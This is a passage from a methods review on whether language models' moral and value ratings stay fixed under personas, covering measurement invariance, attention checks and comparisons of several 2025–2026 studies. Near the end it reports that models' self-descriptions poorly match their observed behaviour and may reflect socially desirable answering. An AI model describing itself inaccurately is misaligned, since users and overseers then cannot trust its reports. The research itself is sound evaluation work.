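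Zhou and colleagues resampled whole questions and, where they used full profiles, the profiles too. They also reported how large a benefit they could have missed when one model used another's multipliers. In 39 of 42 transfers under their more flexible method, the interval ruled out a benefit of one point or more, a reference size they had set in advance. Persona studies that find no change could likewise report how large a change they could have missed.

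### When items move in opposite directions

A dimension's average can stay the same while the ratings of its items change. Suppose a nun rates the chastity item 5 and an item about disgusting acts 2, while a fastidious atheist chef rates them 2 and 5. Both average 3.5 on Purity, so the dimension would pass any equivalence test on its average, although the rating of each item differs by three points.

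Averages are comparable only if the items relate to the value in the same way under every persona, a requirement that psychologists call measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe each answer with the equation

answer to item i = a(i) + λ(i) × value + chance

The intercept, a(i), is the answer when the value is zero, and the loading, λ(i), is how strongly the answer depends on the value. Two groups have metric invariance when their loadings are equal. Strong invariance also requires equal intercepts, and is needed to compare the groups' averages. In the example, the nun's intercepts are high for chastity and low for disgust, and the chef's are the reverse.

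Estimating factor loadings requires many personas in each group, for example 200 religious and 200 non-religious ones, because repeated answers from one persona differ only by chance. A study with a few personas can at least test each item for equivalence. If the average across items passes the test but the individual items don't, only the average counts as fixed.

*Plausible but Not Valid* compared models' factor loadings with people's on a work engagement questionnaire. It used Tucker's φ, a correlation calculated without subtracting the means, so even unrelated lists of positive loadings can score high. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the items and recalculated φ many times. For 10 of the 37 models, the real φ was no higher than the range produced by shuffling, so there was no evidence that the pattern of loadings across items matched the human one.

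*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models that simulate particular people. In one comparison, five of the eight items for a personality trait had significantly different loadings in the simulations than in people. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that failing such tests reveals little about a model's ability, because human groups often fail them too. That is a fair defense of the model, but if religious and non-religious personas interpret the items differently, a difference between their averages is still hard to interpret, as it would be for human groups.

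A persona study that drops items with constant answers loses its best candidates for "fixed" dimensions. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), every persona in one condition gave the same answer about whether an atheist should be allowed to teach. The study left this item out of its correlations, which is reasonable because a correlation can't be calculated for an item whose answers don't vary.

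### Which dimensions move in four studies

Earlier studies found that Harm and Fairness ratings vary least across personas and Purity ratings most. Greco and colleagues report something similar and describe Care, Equality and, to a lesser extent, Proportionality as apparently "culturally-invariant". Their averages support this only for some traits. With so many personas, chance is negligible, and these are the gaps in average Care between the lowest and highest group:

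| Trait that varies | Gap in Care |
|---|---|
| Child-rearing values | 0.16 |
| Trust in other people | 0.20 |
| Views on gender equality | 0.29 |
| Happiness | 0.42 |
| Tolerance of diversity | 0.51 |
| Materialism | 0.68 |

If we use a margin of 0.3 and limit the claim to these items, Care counts as fixed when trust varies but not when materialism does. The study lists Authority among the foundations that vary with culture, yet Equality moved by 0.94 with materialism, slightly more than Authority moved with any single trait in the published table (0.89).

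In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) tested six open models. They used the questionnaire's two unscored items as an attention check and set the pass mark at 92.2%, the share of human respondents who pass it. With the scale in its usual order, Gemma 4-E4B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B passed, while two NorMistral models and the 2024 model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed. The failing models' averages were close to those of Norwegians, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of human-like values. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, answered 5 to most items whatever they were about.

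As a further check, Andersen and Dichas used two strong personas, one that cares most about protecting individuals and one that cares most about loyalty, authority and tradition. They added the rise in Care and Fairness under the first persona to the rise in the other three foundations under the second. The total was 32.6 points for Gemma 4-E4B and 0.4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Neither rise can exceed 30 points, so Gemma's Care and Fairness scores must have differed by at least 2.6 points, or 0.43 per item.

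A persona can also make a model's values measurable when they otherwise wouldn't be. With the scale reversed, Qwen3-8B's chance of passing the attention check was about 30% without a persona and 98% when it played an ordinary Norwegian. A difference between its answers in those two conditions can't count as a change in values, because the baseline wasn't measurable. Reversing the scale changed Gemma's distance from the average Norwegian more than adding the Norwegian persona did.

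Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each scenario set two of Schwartz's values against each other, such as Security against Self-Direction in a dispute over mass surveillance. The model answered with no role, as a stakeholder who supports the value, and as one who opposes it. GPT-4o then judged, from 1 to 6, how strongly each answer expressed the value. These are changes from the answer with no role, averaged over the ten models:

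| Value | With a supporter's role | With an opponent's role | Gap between the roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | +3.03 | −0.17 | 3.20 |
| Universalism | +0.08 | −2.72 | 2.80 |
| Tradition | +1.02 | −0.77 | 1.79 |
| Security | +0.45 | −1.13 | 1.58 |

Testing only supporters would have made Universalism look fixed, and testing only opponents would have done the same for Power. Averages also hide differences between models. On Universalism, the gap between the roles was 1.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite had the smallest gap of all, 0.20 on Tradition, but that figure is based on only nine scenario templates.

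Samway and colleagues gave 11 models from 2025 or earlier 144 scenarios in which a government limits a human right, and scored how far each written reply endorsed the limit, from 1 to 5. They assigned the models two personas, a staunch defender of individual rights and a staunch defender of government authority. In English, scores under the two personas differed by 3.10 on average. Gemma 3 27B scored 2.27 by default but almost 5 as the defender of authority. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.4 in the same role. Because the lowest possible score is 1, its scores under the two personas differed by at most 1.4, which is far below the average but doesn't establish that the change was below 0.3.

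The next table applies a margin of 0.3 to all four studies. Where there is no interval for the change, a verdict of "moves" relies on the published averages.

| Study and models | Cue | Metric | Verdict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greco and colleagues: gpt-oss-20B | Trust in others, within a full persona | Gap in averages, 1 to 5 | Care (0.20) fixed | Care moves with other traits |
| The same | Materialism | The same | Care (0.68), Equality (0.94) and Proportionality (0.62) move | Study calls all three invariant |
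| The same | National pride for Loyalty, religiosity for Purity | The same | Loyalty (1.84) and Purity (at least 1.53) move | None |
| Andersen and Dichas: Gemma 4-E4B | Two opposed moral outlooks | Change per item, 1 to 6 | Care and Fairness (at least 0.43) move | Low variation in earlier studies |
| The same: NorMistral-7B and 11B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | The same | Attention check | Not measurable | Averages look human |
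| Zhang and colleagues: ten models | Stakeholders for and against the value | Gap in judged expression, 1 to 6 | All ten values move on average | Power moves more than Tradition |
| Samway and colleagues: Gemma 3 27B | Defender of government authority | Endorsement, 1 to 5 | Support for limits on rights moves | None |
| The same: Claude Sonnet 4 | Two opposed defenders | The same | Undecided | Easier to steer in Chinese and Romanian than in English |

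The studies disagree most about Power and Tradition. When Lee and colleagues varied religion in older models, Tradition moved far more than Power, but Zhang and colleagues found the reverse. The cues probably explain the difference. A stated religion is relevant to Tradition but has little to do with Power, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested every value with one persona made to support it and one made to oppose it. The first design measures which values an ordinary identity affects, and the second measures how far a role can push each value. A dimension could easily stay fixed under the first design and move under the second.

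### Rival explanations of a fixed dimension

Suppose a model's Care ratings stay within the margin across 50 ordinary personas. Training may have committed the model to caring about others, or it may simply give whichever answer sounds most respectable. The scale may have no room for higher ratings, or the personas may have given the model no reason to change. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

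| Explanation | Evidence in its favor |
|---|---|
| Scale ceiling | The same personas shift the log odds, or the choices between Care and another highly rated value |
| Weak personas | The ratings and log odds stay still under ordinary personas but move under one that rejects the value |
| Socially desirable answers | Only items with one clearly respectable answer stay still |
| Trained commitment | The persona effect is larger before post-training, and the model's actions stay the same even under hostile personas |

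In Zhang and colleagues' study, a supporter's role barely raised Universalism, most likely because of a ceiling effect. With no role, Universalism's average score was already close to the highest that any value reached with a supporter's role. An opponent's role barely lowered Power because Power started near the bottom of the scale.

Ruling out weak personas requires a positive control, a cue that should change the answers if any cue does. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one line of a persona at a time, and the manager's role served as this control. Swapping it for a non-manager's changed the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for swapping the gender. The method could therefore detect an effect, which makes the small gender result informative. That result could still mean that gender has little to do with attitudes to work, rather than that the models resist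 the gender cue.

The evidence on socially desirable answers comes from comparisons between models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one shared pattern explained 47% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Human ratings of how desirable it would be to agree with each of 289 items correlated at −0.39 with the items' links to the pattern. The models therefore differ partly in how socially desirable their answers are, and also in how willing they are to claim inner experiences. The study did not test whether answers to desirable items change less under a persona. A persona study could test this by collecting the same ratings and plotting each item's persona effect against its rating.

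Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence for a trained commitment. They invited models to criticize each value and scored the replies from −2 (critical) to +2 (supportive). Universalism stayed at or above zero in all ten models, averaging 0.79, while six other values scored below zero in every model. In Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, Universalism rose from 0.15 before post-training to 0.58 after it, and Power fell from −0.67 to −1.35. Post-training seems to have strengthened an existing preference, but this comparison covers only one model before and after post-training, and the test used hostile questions instead of personas. Universalism fell by 2.72 points when the models played its opponents, so a model can defend a value when asked about it and still argue against it in a role.

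Claude Sonnet 4's resistance to the government persona also seems to come from training. Samway and colleagues suggest that its safety training in English may not carry over fully to other languages, whereas a general commitment to human rights should be as hard to shift in Chinese as in English.

Commitment and desirability are the hardest pair to separate, because developers may train models to give answers that people approve of. Observing what the model does is the best way to tell them apart, and questionnaire answers are a poor substitute. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had each model describe its own behavior 30 times, then had people rate its replies to ordinary requests. The self-descriptions were highly consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. For caution, the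 correlation was −0.14, even though people and model judges agreed fairly well on which models were careful (0.63). Contreras compared models without personas, so the result may not hold for one model across personas. Still, a developer who wants to call a fixed Care rating a commitment should give the model real tasks under the same personas and check whether it treats people the same way in each.
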